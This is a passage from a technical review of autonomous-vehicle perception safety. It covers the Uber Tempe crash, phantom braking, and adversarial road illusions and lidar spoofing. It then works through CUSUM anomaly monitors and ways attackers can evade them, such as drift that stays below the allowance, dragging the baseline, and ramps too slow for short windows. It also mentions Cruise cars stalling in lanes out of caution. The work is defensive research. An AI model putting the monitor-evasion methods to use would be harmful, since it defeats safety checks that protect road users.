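Simulations by the two companies suggest that these changes could have prevented the crash. In Uber's simulation, the new software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Volvo simulated its standard emergency braking with 20 variations of her movement. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's log recorded the emergency, and the car missed her in 17 of the 20. Slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so the car did not have to stop. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result would probably have been somewhat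 worse.

Uber also reported that removing the wait had not increased false alarms. But the company was then testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about what would have happened at 45 mph on Tempe's roads.

### The time budget

How long a car can afford to wait depends on how far away it first detects the object. Take that sight distance, subtract the distance the car needs for braking, and whatever remains is the distance it can cover while deciding. At speed v and with braking at a steady rate a, the time available is

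t = (sight distance − v² / 2a) / v.

The examples below assume gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared for a stop sign and braking at 7, Uber's maximum, for people. The Tempe row starts from the first radar detection. The distances in the other rows are illustrative.

| Situation | Speed | Sight distance | Braking distance | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign on an open road | 50 km/h | 80 m | 32 m | 3.4 s |
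| Pedestrian stepping out | 50 km/h | 20 m | 14 m | 0.4 s |
| Pedestrian stepping out | 30 km/h | 20 m | 5 m | 1.8 s |
| Pedestrian in Tempe | 44 mph (71 km/h) | 107 m | 28 m | 4.0 s |

Any delay in the brakes themselves has to come out of the last column too.

A rule that needs five frames at ten frames a second leaves almost three seconds to spare for the stop sign, but it is slightly too slow for the pedestrian at 50 km/h. Driving at 30 km/h gives the car four times as long to decide, so a car that expects to need more evidence, for example beside a row of parked vans, can slow down before anyone appears.

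In Tempe the car had about four seconds to decide but took 4.4 seconds to register the emergency, so by this estimate it was already too late to stop when action suppression began. The lost history and repeated misclassification therefore caused more of the delay than action suppression, which then used up most of the time left to slow the car before impact. If the software had registered the danger 4.5 seconds before impact, as Uber's later version did, a one-second wait would still have left enough room to stop.

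Impact speed rises quickly once the car exceeds the time budget. If the car doing 50 km/h waits half a second before braking for the pedestrian 20 metres away, it hits them at about 11 km/h. If it waits a full second, it hits them at about 37 km/h. Waiting takes away the last metres of braking, which would have reduced the speed most, because a braking car loses more speed per metre as it slows.

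### Illusions that start at eight metres

Some attacks leave almost no time for a trend to develop. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) designed pictures of cars to be painted flat on the road, stretched so that they look three-dimensional from the height and distance of an approaching car's camera. They tested the pictures on four detectors in a driving simulator. The pictures began to fool detectors at about 10 metres and worked best at 6 to 8 metres, depending on the detector, the weather and the light.

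A car covers eight metres in 0.6 seconds at 30 mph and in about 0.4 seconds at 40 mph. Shuvo and Hossain give a time of 0.18 seconds at 50 mph and compare it with a minimum of 1.5 seconds for a safe manoeuvre.

At ten frames a second, 0.6 seconds is six frames. A monitor would record a jump in its anomaly score and perhaps five more readings, too few to show whether the score settles or stays high. A rule that confirms an object after five frames would finish just in time, but it would confirm a car that isn't there, because at this range the more easily fooled detectors report a car in every frame. A faster camera would supply more frames, but they would show the same picture from nearly the same place.

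A car travelling at 30 mph has no time to wait if a real obstacle appears eight metres ahead. Even braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 13 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 18 mph if it braked at once. Waiting half a second would use up nearly seven of the eight metres. The car therefore has to act on what it knows when the object appears, including what it saw beforehand. A real car rarely appears in a stretch of road that the camera has just seen empty, but a pedestrian can step out from behind a van at eight metres.

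The study shows that an attacker can choose where an illusion starts to work, and so can leave the car less time than any confirmation rule needs. It doesn't show that a complete driving system would brake for these pictures, because it measured success by the share of frames that the detector misread. A car with lidar would also have depth data showing whether the road was flat.

### The cost of braking for nothing

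If a car avoids these delays by braking for everything, the vehicle behind may hit it. Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in the 18 months before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed unnecessary braking, but they help explain why Uber wanted to avoid sudden stops.

The best public records come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. NHTSA (2024) investigated Cruise, a robotaxi company, and counted 7,632 hard-braking events. It found that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured pedestrians, cyclists or other vulnerable road users. That is about one crash for every 760 events, but the events include justified braking, so this isn't the crash rate for false alarms. Cruise recalled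 the software on all 1,194 of its cars.

NHTSA (2025) also examined Zoox, another robotaxi company, after its cars braked suddenly and were hit from behind. It recorded four crashes and three injuries. The triggers included a motorcyclist approaching fast from behind and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk, according to the recall notice (NHTSA, 2025). Those road users were real, so a car can correctly detect an object and still brake when it shouldn't.

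"Phantom braking", in which a car slows for no visible reason, became widely known through Tesla's cars. NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022 after 354 complaints in nine months. A Washington Post analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) found that about a third of the slowdowns in the complaints happened on two-lane roads or highways, for example as a truck approached from the other direction.

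NHTSA (2026) closed the investigation on 29 June without requiring any action from Tesla. By then it covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reported incidents. Cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speeds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The regulator identified no collisions, and complaints had fallen from 45 in 2024 to 3 in the first half of 2026, after software updates. It cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers but said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

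NHTSA (2025) took a similar case against Honda a stage further, upgrading it from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis in January 2025, after 475 reports that emergency braking may have activated with nothing in the way. Three of the reports alleged a crash. An undated copy of the record, *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, lists the case as pending, with no recall.

The same trade-off now affects the rules for new cars. A US standard will require automatic emergency braking that works at up to 90 mph and avoids pedestrians in a range of tests. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026), the regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031. It said current systems struggle to avoid collisions at high speed and in low light, and asked for data on false activations and the dangers of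 unexpected braking.

These records rarely show what the perception system had detected, so they can't be used to count the cars that reacted to a false object. The cause is clearer in two well-known cases. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* describes a Tesla that repeatedly braked on the same stretch of road, beside a billboard with a picture of a stop sign that reminded drivers to stop for school buses. The owner, Andy Weedman, worked out the connection himself, according to Futurism, and filmed the car stopping.

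In the other case, an Arizona man named Jason Carr stopped several Waymo robotaxis by wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. The OECD's incident record, *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), lists no actual harm. Some viewers objected that the cars might have stopped for a pedestrian, so Carr repeated the test from the sidewalk, and Carscoops reports that a car stopped again. According to CarExpert, it drove on once he walked away or hid the shirt. The shirt is therefore the likely cause, but a man standing at the kerb may also have contributed, and a test with a plain shirt would have helped separate the two.

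A longer wait might have helped with a shirt that someone showed only for a moment, but it would not have helped with the billboard, which stays in place for the whole approach.

### What can a car do while it is undecided?

A car can brake gently while it collects more frames, rather than either ignoring an object or braking as hard as it can. Suppose again that the pedestrian is 20 metres away, and the car is travelling at 50 km/h and needs half a second to confirm what it has detected. If it keeps its speed during that half-second and then brakes hard, it hits the pedestrian at 11 km/h. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared during the half-second and then brakes hard, it stops about 2.5 metres short. If the detection turns out to be false, the car has lost about 5 km/h and can speed up again.

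The same approach could have helped in Tempe. If the car had braked at 2 metres per second squared from 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was tracking something in the next lane that it could not classify consistently, it would have reached the crossing point about a second later, at 23 mph instead of 39. The woman would have had another second to walk clear. But at that point the software did not predict that she would enter the car's lane, and a car that slowed for every uncertain object beside its path would make slow progress through a city. It would be reasonable to slow only for objects close to the lane whose classification keeps changing.

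Tesla's record offers some support for gentle braking. Slowing by 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about a third of g, slightly more than the gentle braking in the example, and NHTSA found no collisions among thousands of such reports. But those cars had drivers, who usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. A driverless car would have to cancel the braking itself, and an attacker could trigger the braking repeatedly.

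How hard to brake should depend on the cost of each mistake as well as on how likely the object is to be real. Let p be the probability that the object is real, M the harm from failing to brake for a real object, and F the harm from braking for a false one. Braking is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

If failing to brake for a pedestrian is 100 times as harmful as braking hard for nothing, the car should brake once p exceeds about 1%. Suppose one in every hundred new candidates is a real object. A single detection by the detector from the earlier example of Wald's test then raises the probability to about 4%. Under the formula, the car should therefore brake, even though 96% of such detections are false. Braking hard every time would soon make the car unbearable for passengers and dangerous for drivers behind it. Gentle braking has a much lower F, so it suits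 low probabilities better, and the car can save hard braking for when the evidence is stronger or time has run out.

The formula compares braking now with not braking at all, but the car can often decide later. For a stop sign 80 metres away, waiting another frame makes almost no difference, so the car should wait. For a pedestrian 20 metres away, each frame of waiting uses up 1.4 of the 6 metres available. Stopping for a false stop sign on a motorway could cause a serious crash, which is a further reason to require stronger evidence there than at a crossroads.

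Stopping completely is not a safe default either. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that its cars sometimes paused for long periods because they were designed to favour caution when unsure of the safest path. San Francisco's transport authority was still hearing of blocked lanes. NHTSA later found that none of the stoppages it reviewed had led to a crash or injury, but noted that the risk depends heavily on where the car stops.

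Finally, when one piece of data may be wrong, a car's software should set aside only that piece. In Tempe, the software could not reliably classify the object and discarded its past positions. Uber's revised software kept the positions and changed only the label. A monitor for attacks should do the same. If it flags a camera's reading of "stop sign" as suspect, it can withhold that label from the planner while the tracker keeps recording that something is there and whether it moves. A monitor that deleted the whole track at every alarm would repeat the fault in Tempe, and anyone able to trigger the alarm could make the car lose track of a real pedestrian.

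## How can a monitor tell a single jump from a continuing deviation?

A monitor that watches for attacks can wait for more frames to see whether the anomaly score stays high, just as a tracker waits to see whether the detector keeps finding an object. The standard method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total of anomaly scores, subtracts a fixed allowance in every frame, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Unlike a single jump, which adds to the total once, a continuing deviation adds to it in every frame.

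### How the running total works

CUSUM follows from Wald's sequential test, which weighed "real" against "spurious" in the track confirmation example. Here the monitor weighs "attack" against "normal", and its evidence is the anomaly score s. Suppose that normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that an attack raises the mean to 1. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is then

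log [ P(s | attack) / P(s | normal) ] = s²/2 − (s − 1)²/2 = s − 0.5.

Each frame therefore adds its score minus 0.5 to the total. This 0.5 is the allowance, k, which is half the rise that the monitor is meant to detect.

Wald's test assumes that one explanation holds from the first frame to the last. But an attack may begin after an hour of normal driving. By then, at ten frames a second, the total would be about 18,000 points below zero, and the attack would have to make up all of that before it raised an alarm. CUSUM avoids the problem by never letting the total fall below zero:

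C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + s(t) − k).

The monitor raises an alarm when C(t) reaches the threshold h. Because of the reset, C(t) equals the largest sum over any run of consecutive frames ending at t, or zero if every such sum is negative. The monitor therefore doesn't need the attack's start time as an input.

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes the aim as detecting a change as soon as possible while keeping false alarms below a set limit. Guo and Su's *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) states that the CUSUM rule gives the shortest possible average delay in the worst case, provided that the designer knows how scores behave both before and after the change. The designer of an attack monitor can record normal driving but has to guess what scores an attack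 will produce.

### A stop sign and a weak attack

Suppose k = 0.5, h = 8, and quiet frames score 0. A real stop sign comes into view and scores 6 in one frame. The monitor then accounts for it, and the score returns to 0. The total jumps to 5.5, which is below h, so there is no alarm. It then falls by 0.5 in each quiet frame and reaches zero after 11 of them.

An attack that scores only 1, but does so in every frame, adds 0.5 each time. The total reaches 8 after 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds at ten frames a second, and the monitor raises an alarm. For any constant score s above k, the detection delay in frames is

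h / (s − k), rounded up.

*A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (2026), a paper on false satellite timing signals, gives almost the same formula. A test on real signals in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) suggests that the formula works well in practice. AIS is the radio system ships use to broadcast their identity and position, and the paper's detector checks whether a broadcast comes from the transmitter it identifies as its source. For unfamiliar transmitters, the formula predicted a delay of 16.9 radio bursts, and the measured median was 16.4. At a false alarm rate of 5%, CUSUM caught 85.3% of the unfamiliar transmitters, compared with 65.9% for a rule that judged each burst separately.

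Real scores fluctuate even when nothing happens, and given enough time this noise will push the total to any threshold. If the noise follows the bell curve above and is independent from frame to frame, a standard approximation gives these averages at ten frames a second:

| Threshold h | Delay for an attack that scores 1 on average | Time between false alarms from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 s | 32 minutes |
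| 12 | 2.4 s | 29 hours |
| 16 | 3.2 s | about 1,600 hours |

Doubling the threshold doubles the delay but makes false alarms from noise about 3,000 times rarer, so a higher threshold is much better when there is time to wait. However, scores on a real road are rarely independent, so the true intervals between false alarms would be shorter than those in the table, which also leaves out false alarms that real objects cause. With a high threshold, the evidence can also end before the monitor raises an alarm. In the ship-radio tests, where each trial ended after 50 bursts, the highest threshold cut false alarms to 1% of genuine trials but missed 37% of the unfamiliar transmitters.

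### Two real objects in quick succession

With k = 0.5 and h = 8, the monitor raises false alarms on a busy street. Suppose a second real object, also scoring 6, appears six quiet frames after the stop sign. The total has fallen from 5.5 to 2.5 by then, and the new object raises it by 5.5 to exactly 8, which triggers the alarm. Any shorter gap would also trigger it. If real objects like these appear more often than once every 12 frames on average, the total keeps climbing until it reaches the threshold.

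Capping each score before adding it removes this error. With a cap of 2, a real object adds only 1.5 to the total, however surprising it is, and three quiet frames cancel that increase.

| What happens | Without a cap | With scores capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A real sign scores 6 in one frame | Total peaks at 5.5, no alarm | Total peaks at 1.5, no alarm |
| Two real signs, six quiet frames apart | False alarm | Total peaks at 1.5, no alarm |
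| An attack scores 1 in every frame | Alarm after 16 frames | Alarm after 16 frames |
| An attack scores 6 in every frame | Alarm after 2 frames | Alarm after 6 frames |
| An attack scores 6 in one frame | No alarm | No alarm |
| An attack scores 10 in one frame | Alarm at once | No alarm |

The cap makes the monitor slower to react to strong attacks. With the cap, the monitor also can't tell a one-frame attack from a real sign, since each adds 1.5 to the total, which then falls back to zero. Any attack that lasts five frames or fewer now goes undetected, no matter how strong it is. A roadside display could flash a false sign in that time, and a car that stores signs in memory could keep reacting to it long after the total has returned to zero.

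Statisticians use caps for a similar reason. *Robust Sequential Detection in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2018) assumes that a small share of observations are outliers that could take any value, and limits how much evidence each observation can contribute so that no outlier can determine the result alone. On the road, real objects coming into view correspond to these outliers. In manufacturing, Márquez (2020), in *Online process monitoring using a multivariate CUSUM approach with winsorization*, combined a capped CUSUM for small, lasting shifts with a separate chart for isolated jumps. A car could also run both, but the chart for jumps would react to every stop sign that came out from behind a truck, so it could prompt a closer look but not serve as an attack alarm.

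### The assumption behind the test

CUSUM separates attacks from real objects only if a real object stops being surprising once the monitor has accounted for it, while an attack keeps conflicting with something. In the formula, this means the average score must fall below k soon after a real object appears and stay above k for as long as an attack lasts.

A real object may take several frames to become unsurprising. Suppose the stop sign's score halves in each frame, from 6 to 3 to 1.5. Without a cap, the total reaches 5.5 in the first frame and 8 in the second, which triggers a false alarm for a single real sign. With scores capped at 2, the total peaks at 4.25. Capping therefore also prevents false alarms when the monitor adapts slowly, as long as it doesn't adapt too slowly.

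The choice of score matters more than the way the monitor adds it up, because it is harder to ensure that an attack keeps scoring high. A poster that the detector takes for a stop sign stays in one place and grows as the car approaches, like a real sign. Once the poster has appeared in one frame, a world model can predict it in the next, so the score drops and CUSUM never raises an alarm. Similarly, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues found that a surprise score works poorly against a deception that stays consistent over time. To keep scoring high, the attack has to conflict with something that the attacker has not also changed, for example when lidar shows flat road where the camera reports a car.

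Some scores also stay high for real objects, such as when a monitor checks the scene against a map that lacks a newly installed stop sign. *Quickest Change Detection with Confusing Change* (2024) studies such harmless changes, identifies cases that ordinary CUSUM procedures cannot handle, and proposes procedures that keep two totals. A car might use one total to compare "attack" with "nothing new" and another to compare "attack" with "real sign missing from the map", and raise an alarm only when both are high. This can work only if attacks and unmapped signs produce different patterns of scores.

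The defence in *AdROD*, which activates when a stop sign stays missing for too long, also checks how the sign vanished. An object that recedes from view normally shrinks before it disappears, while a successful hiding attack makes it disappear at full size. But a van that pulls in front of the sign has the same effect, so this check can't rule out a harmless cause.

### What happened when researchers used it

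*Digital Twin Degradation* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) used CUSUM to detect attacks on industrial systems. A digital twin is a software model that predicts what a plant's sensors should read. The twin in this study was a neural network, trained only on normal operation, that predicted the plant's state 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps ahead from the last 50 readings. A second model scored how unusual the pattern of prediction errors was, including whether the errors grew over time, and CUSUM added up these scores with k = 0.05 and h = 3. The researchers expected late or missing data to cause brief inconsistencies and attacks to cause lasting ones.

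The detector was tested on three public datasets with labelled attacks: SWaT, from a water treatment testbed; HAI, from an industrial control system; and BATADAL, from a simulated water network. Each test was repeated with the twin's input delayed by ten steps.

| Dataset and input | Attacks detected | Mean delay | Steps between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, normal input | 35 of 35 | 22 steps | 72 |
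| SWaT, late input | 35 of 35 | 26 steps | 61 |
| HAI, normal input | 48 of 50 | 28 steps | 208 |
| HAI, late input | 49 of 50 | 44 steps | 60 |
| BATADAL, normal input | 2 of 5 | 10 steps | 200 |
| BATADAL, late input | 4 of 5 | 12 steps | 60 |

Kampourakis and colleagues report false alarm rates between 0.48% and 1.67%. The last column converts these to average intervals, assuming that the rate counts new false alarms per time step. The detector holds each alarm for 10 steps and then suppresses new ones for 50, so its alarms must start at least 60 steps apart. The intervals suggest that, with late input, it raised false alarms about as often as these rules allowed. A detector that does this will raise an alarm during almost any attack longer than 60 steps, even if it isn't responding to the attack. This could explain why it caught more attacks on HAI and BATADAL when its input was late,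 though the paper suggests that the delay made the attacks more visible.

The HAI result with normal input is the most convincing, because the detector caught 48 of 50 attacks after 28 steps on average, while false alarms were about 208 steps apart. The settings filter out isolated jumps less well than the paper implies, because with a threshold of 3 and no cap, a single score just above 3 standard deviations is enough to raise an alarm.

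These tests used real manipulation, which is rare in this literature. But an industrial plant has a fixed set of tanks, pumps and valves, and new ones don't come into view as objects do on a road. The study therefore supports using CUSUM against lasting manipulation, but provides little evidence about whether it can tell an attack from the genuine appearance of a new object.

### A separate threshold for each kind of driving

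The normal level of error changes during a drive. Guo and Su studied trajectory prediction, which forecasts where nearby road users will go. In three sets of traffic recordings, the prediction errors fell into a low-error group and a high-error group, called modes. The high-error mode made up between 6% and 42% of errors, depending on the recordings and the prediction model. A single threshold would be too strict in one mode or too loose in the other, so their monitor keeps a separate running total and threshold for each. It chooses the mode by the size of the latest error, not by the type of road.

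In simulated runs with the same false alarm level, the separate thresholds reduced the average delay from 18.7 steps to 11.2 when each mode tended to persist for a while, and from 17.2 to 12.0 when the modes switched irregularly. When the mode never changed, the delay fell by only half a step. An earlier monitor from the same group, in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), used a single threshold. It raised an alarm after 3 samples when it modeled normal errors as a mixture of several distributions, compared with 8 when it used one distribution.

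Guo and Su created abnormal data by altering recorded movements with an attack algorithm that kept them physically possible. The altered movements stood in for unusual traffic, and nobody tried to deceive the monitor itself. An attacker might be able to do so by increasing the prediction error so that the monitor selects the high-error mode, where large errors are normal. Choosing the mode from something independent of the prediction error would be safer, but Guo and Su found that the number of road users, their speeds and the local map did not reliably indicate the mode.

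The monitor also judged how objects moved, not whether they existed. The approach could still work for object perception, because real objects appear more often on a shopping street than on an empty motorway. A higher threshold on the shopping street would prevent many false alarms, but attacks there would take longer to detect.

### Ten alarms an hour

Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, built an alarm for a small off-road robot that follows a path chosen by other software. A neural network uses the camera image to estimate the probability that a person would soon judge it unsafe to continue. The allowance is high, at 3 standard deviations above the typical score, so about 97% of normal frames add nothing to the total. For each new site, the researchers set the threshold from a two-minute drive, with a target of at most ten false alarms an hour. Two minutes is very short for this purpose, since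 the target rate would produce only a third of an alarm on average in that time. Even so, the actual rates at the five test sites ranged from 7.3 to 12.9 an hour.

The system detected 85 of 142 hazardous events. A rule that judged each frame separately, using the same scores and the same target, detected 53, so adding up evidence helped. The allowance was essential too, since a rule that added the last eight scores without one detected only 26.

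Kang and Seo also trained the network on the moment when a person took control, instead of the earlier moment when the danger became visible. This version detected only 34 events. They explain that it occasionally gave extremely high scores during normal driving, which kept the running total above the threshold for many frames and used up the permitted false alarms. Capping the scores might have prevented this, but they didn't test it.

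The robot faced only natural hazards, such as steep side slopes and dense bushes, and no attacks. These hazards develop over several seconds, which suits CUSUM better than a sign that appears in one frame. The median alarm came 3.7 seconds after the danger became visible, slightly more than the 3.4 seconds available for the stop sign in the earlier time budget. Ten false alarms an hour may be tolerable for a robot with a supervisor, but would be far too many for a passenger car that brakes or stops at each one.

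### Attacks that stay below the allowance

*A Conditional Timing Protection Level* points out that CUSUM never raises an alarm if the score stays at or below k, so a patient attacker can evade it. In the paper's example, an attacker shifted a satellite timing signal so slowly that the test based on the receiver's own clock never triggered, and a different monitor had to catch the attack.

In the stop sign example, an attack that scores 0.6 in every frame takes 80 frames to raise an alarm, and one that scores 0.5 never does. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, the car captures only about 57 frames during the 80-metre approach, so the monitor misses any attack with a constant score of up to about 0.6. Lowering k would detect such attacks, but it would also let ordinary noise build up.

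In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) tested whether several kinds of detector could detect slow drift in the velocity readings of four simulated robots that walk, run or hop. Each robot had a world model that predicted its next state. After 300 normal steps, Hong began adding a steadily growing error to the readings. Each detector went from almost never detecting the drift to almost always detecting it over a narrow range of drift rates. Larger world models predicted more accurately but didn't make drift easier to detect, because the main detector measured prediction errors relative to their normal variation, which had also shrunk.

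When the added error oscillated around zero instead of growing, none of the detectors caught it, even at the highest intensity. The reason may be that the oscillation was slow, taking 100 steps per cycle, so each false reading was close to what the model would predict from the previous false reading. This is more likely than Hong's explanation, that the positive and negative deviations cancel out, because Hong's monitor used squared errors, which are never negative. Signed errors would cancel in a running total. If the scores in the worked example alternated between +1 and −1, the total would never rise above 0.5.

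Hong's comparison also exaggerates the difference between steady drift and oscillation. At one intensity, steady drift raised the power of the prediction error to about 200 times its normal level, while an oscillation left it roughly unchanged. But the drift grew by 0.01 at each step and could reach 7 over the remaining 700 steps, while the oscillation never exceeded 0.01. Oscillation still seems harder to detect. On the same robot, the most sensitive detectors began to detect steady drift that would have reached only about 0.2, but missed an oscillation of 0.5.

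A one-legged robot called Hopper often fell before any detector reacted. At one drift rate it fell after 25 steps on average, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of evidence. Hopper was unusually fragile and fell in about half of its runs even with almost no drift, but a car that has to brake within a second faces the same problem.

Hong also tried CUSUM, but its false alarm rate was above 95% even without drift, because the normal level of prediction error kept changing. Hong concludes that CUSUM is fundamentally unsuited to monitoring world models. That seems too strong, since Kang and Seo kept false alarms close to their target by using a high allowance and setting the threshold on local driving. Their score, though, came from a network trained to recognise danger, not from the errors of a world model. None of Hong's robots used a camera, so it is unknown whether the same drift thresholds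 exist for images of a road.

### Short windows and long ones

In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) measured how slow a manipulation has to be to go undetected on a surgical robot used for research. Their main monitor analyzed movement in windows of 0.227 seconds. They altered the reported joint angles in recordings of normal operation, either in one step, in a steady ramp or with random noise.

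The monitor could pick out a sudden step of 0.019 degrees, which is 0.14 mm at the tip of the instrument. It could pick out a ramp only if the angle changed by 0.174 degrees within the window, or 1.3 mm at the tip, which already exceeds the 1 mm that the researchers treat as the largest acceptable error. Any ramp slower than

0.174° / 0.227 s ≈ 0.77° per second

therefore escapes every window, however far it eventually goes. At half a degree per second, the reported angle would be wrong by 5 degrees after ten seconds.

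Zhang and colleagues added a second, hourly check to catch slow changes. The robot's cables stretch with use, which makes the reported joint angle drift from the true one. The check measures this error with an external sensor, then tests whether it matches the stretch indicated by two other motors on the same cable. It could detect a mismatch of 0.65 mm. An attacker can evade it by altering both signals in the right proportion, which they need to estimate only to within 10%.

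The two checks also leave a large gap between their timescales. The short windows miss a ramp of half a degree per second, which exceeds 1 mm in less than a third of a second, and the next hourly check may be many minutes away. Intermediate windows of a second or a minute might cover part of this gap, but the study did not test any.

Even the figures for the short windows make the monitor look better than it is. A manipulated window scored higher than a normal one 90% of the time, which is not enough for a usable alarm. The monitor checks 15,850 windows an hour, so a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 158 false alarms an hour. When the researchers fixed the false alarm rate in advance, they found no size of step, ramp or noise that the monitor could reliably detect.

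On the road, an attacker could use a projector to brighten a false sign gradually or move a false lane line a centimetre at a time. A monitor that compares successive images might find nothing unusual in any frame. At some point the detector would suddenly report a sign, although the image had barely changed. This is weak evidence of an attack, because it also happens whenever a car approaches a real sign from far away and the sign grows slowly in the image until the detector recognises it.

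### Dragging the baseline

Many monitors measure how far a reading departs from recent readings, because light, weather and traffic change during a drive. An attacker can take advantage of this by changing what counts as normal. Suppose that the monitor's baseline moves one-tenth of the way towards each new reading, and that the score is the gap between the two. If the attacker raises the reading by 0.05 in every frame, the baseline follows, and the gap levels off at

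0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5.

With k = 0.5, the running total stays at zero. After 100 frames, the attacker has moved the reading by 5 standard deviations, and the monitor still classifies it as normal.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured this effect on simulated aircraft engine data. Its monitor checks estimates of how many cycles of use an engine has left. The true number can't rise, and it falls by at most one per cycle, so the monitor projects its last 30 accepted estimates forward and rejects any new estimate that is too far from the projection. It leaves rejected estimates out of later projections.

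An attacker with a single attempt could make a healthy engine seem to need immediate maintenance in 4.6% of cases without being caught. An attacker who moved the estimate a little at a time succeeded in 63.8%, because each accepted estimate became part of the reference for the next. These figures assume an ideal attacker, so they are upper limits. The gradual attacker's success rate rose to 86.8% when the monitor used a shorter history of only five past estimates. Making that version sensitive enough to raise four times as many false alarms only reduced the rate to 77.5%.

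Arunkumar and colleagues propose anchoring the baseline to a verified state, such as an inspection result, so that the attacker can't shift it between inspections. With an inspection every 25 cycles, the patient attacker's success rate fell to 48.0%, from 63.8% with no anchor. With one every 50 cycles, it rose slightly to 65.5%, because the engine had changed too much since the last inspection for the old reference to be useful.

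A verified state goes out of date much faster on the road than in an engine, which wears slowly and predictably. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second, so a view that was correct a few seconds ago is little help in detecting a pedestrian who is about to step out. For fixed objects such as signs, a trusted map could serve as the anchor, but CUSUM would then raise an alarm for a real temporary sign as well as for a false one. If the monitor instead adds every new object to the baseline after a few frames, it accepts the false sign along with the real one.

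A monitor could avoid both errors by adding a new object to the baseline only when independent evidence supports it, such as a lidar return that shows an upright panel in the right place. The score would then fall for a real sign and stay high for one projected onto a flat wall. A printed poster on a real signpost would still be added to the baseline, because it also has the right shape.

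## Can an object's history show that it is false?

A real car ahead was farther away or in another lane a second ago, a real stop sign grows in the image as the vehicle approaches it, and a real pedestrian in the road was on the pavement or behind something before. A false object may have no such history, or one that doesn't fit what it appears to be. A monitor can therefore check earlier frames as well as waiting for later ones. Researchers built several checks on this idea between 2021 and 2023. The main difficulty is that a real pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van has no recorded history either.

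### Comparing a detection with predicted motion

An attacker can fire laser pulses at a lidar sensor so that it records points where nothing stands, and the detector may take those points for a car or a person. You, Hau and Demetriou (2021), in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, designed a check called 3D-TC2 to catch these fakes. It has three phases:

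1. **Prediction.** A network called MotionNet takes the previous 20 lidar frames and predicts what will occupy each cell of a grid of the scene seen from above: a vehicle, a bike, a pedestrian, something else or background. Meanwhile, an ordinary detector finds objects in the current frame.
2. **Alignment.** The software flattens each detected box onto the same grid.
3. **Comparison.** It counts the predicted categories of the cells under the box. If the most common one differs from the detector's class, it flags the object.

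A fake car that appears in only one frame has no points in earlier frames, so MotionNet should predict background where the detector reports a car.

Chengzeng You and colleagues took ten recorded drives from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and inserted one fake object into each of 362 frames, 5 to 8 metres ahead of the car. They ran two detectors, PointPillars and SECOND, and counted how many of the fakes that fooled a detector were caught by the check.

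| Fake object | Caught with PointPillars | Caught with SECOND |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 348 of 353 (98.6%) | 343 of 349 (98.3%) |
| Pedestrian | 185 of 325 (56.9%) | 75 of 158 (47.5%) |
| Cyclist | 324 of 341 (95.0%) | 157 of 343 (45.8%) |

The paper shows how well MotionNet's predictions matched real objects when there was no attack, though it gives no separate false alarm rate. Within 8 metres, with PointPillars, the predictions matched 85% of the cells in car boxes and 56% of those in pedestrian boxes, but only 12 of the 989 cells in cyclist boxes. Under the majority rule, the check would flag nearly every real cyclist at that range, so catching 95% of the fake ones is little evidence that it can tell the two apart.

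### Comparing points instead of boxes

In *ADoPT*, Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) blamed such errors on the detector's boxes, which can fit loosely and often miss small objects. Their method uses the raw lidar points instead. It keeps the last ten frames, which cover one second, and estimates how far each point has moved. It then shifts all the old points to where they should be now, adds the points of the new frame, and groups nearby points into clusters. Any cluster that contains an old point counts as an object with a history, and ADoPT discards it. If enough points remain in the other clusters, it raises an alarm.

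Fake points can spoil the motion estimate, because the software may match part of a real car to them. ADoPT therefore looks for the motion that minimises

L = L_match + 2 × L_coherence.

The first term adds up the squared distances between each shifted old point and the nearest new point, and the reverse. The second is

L_coherence = (1/N²) × Σ ‖f(p) − f(q)‖²,

where f(p) is the estimated movement of point p, the sum covers pairs of points in the same cluster, and N is the number of clustered points. This term grows when neighbouring points move in different directions, so it keeps a fake object from pulling a real one apart.

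Cho and colleagues tested two kinds of attack. Dense attacks inject up to 200 points and fool the detector 96 to 97% of the time. Sparse attacks inject up to 64 and succeed less than 21% of the time.

| Attack | Attacked frames detected | Normal frames wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, fake car | 97.2% | 4.5% |
| Dense, fake cyclist | 98.3% | 4.5% |
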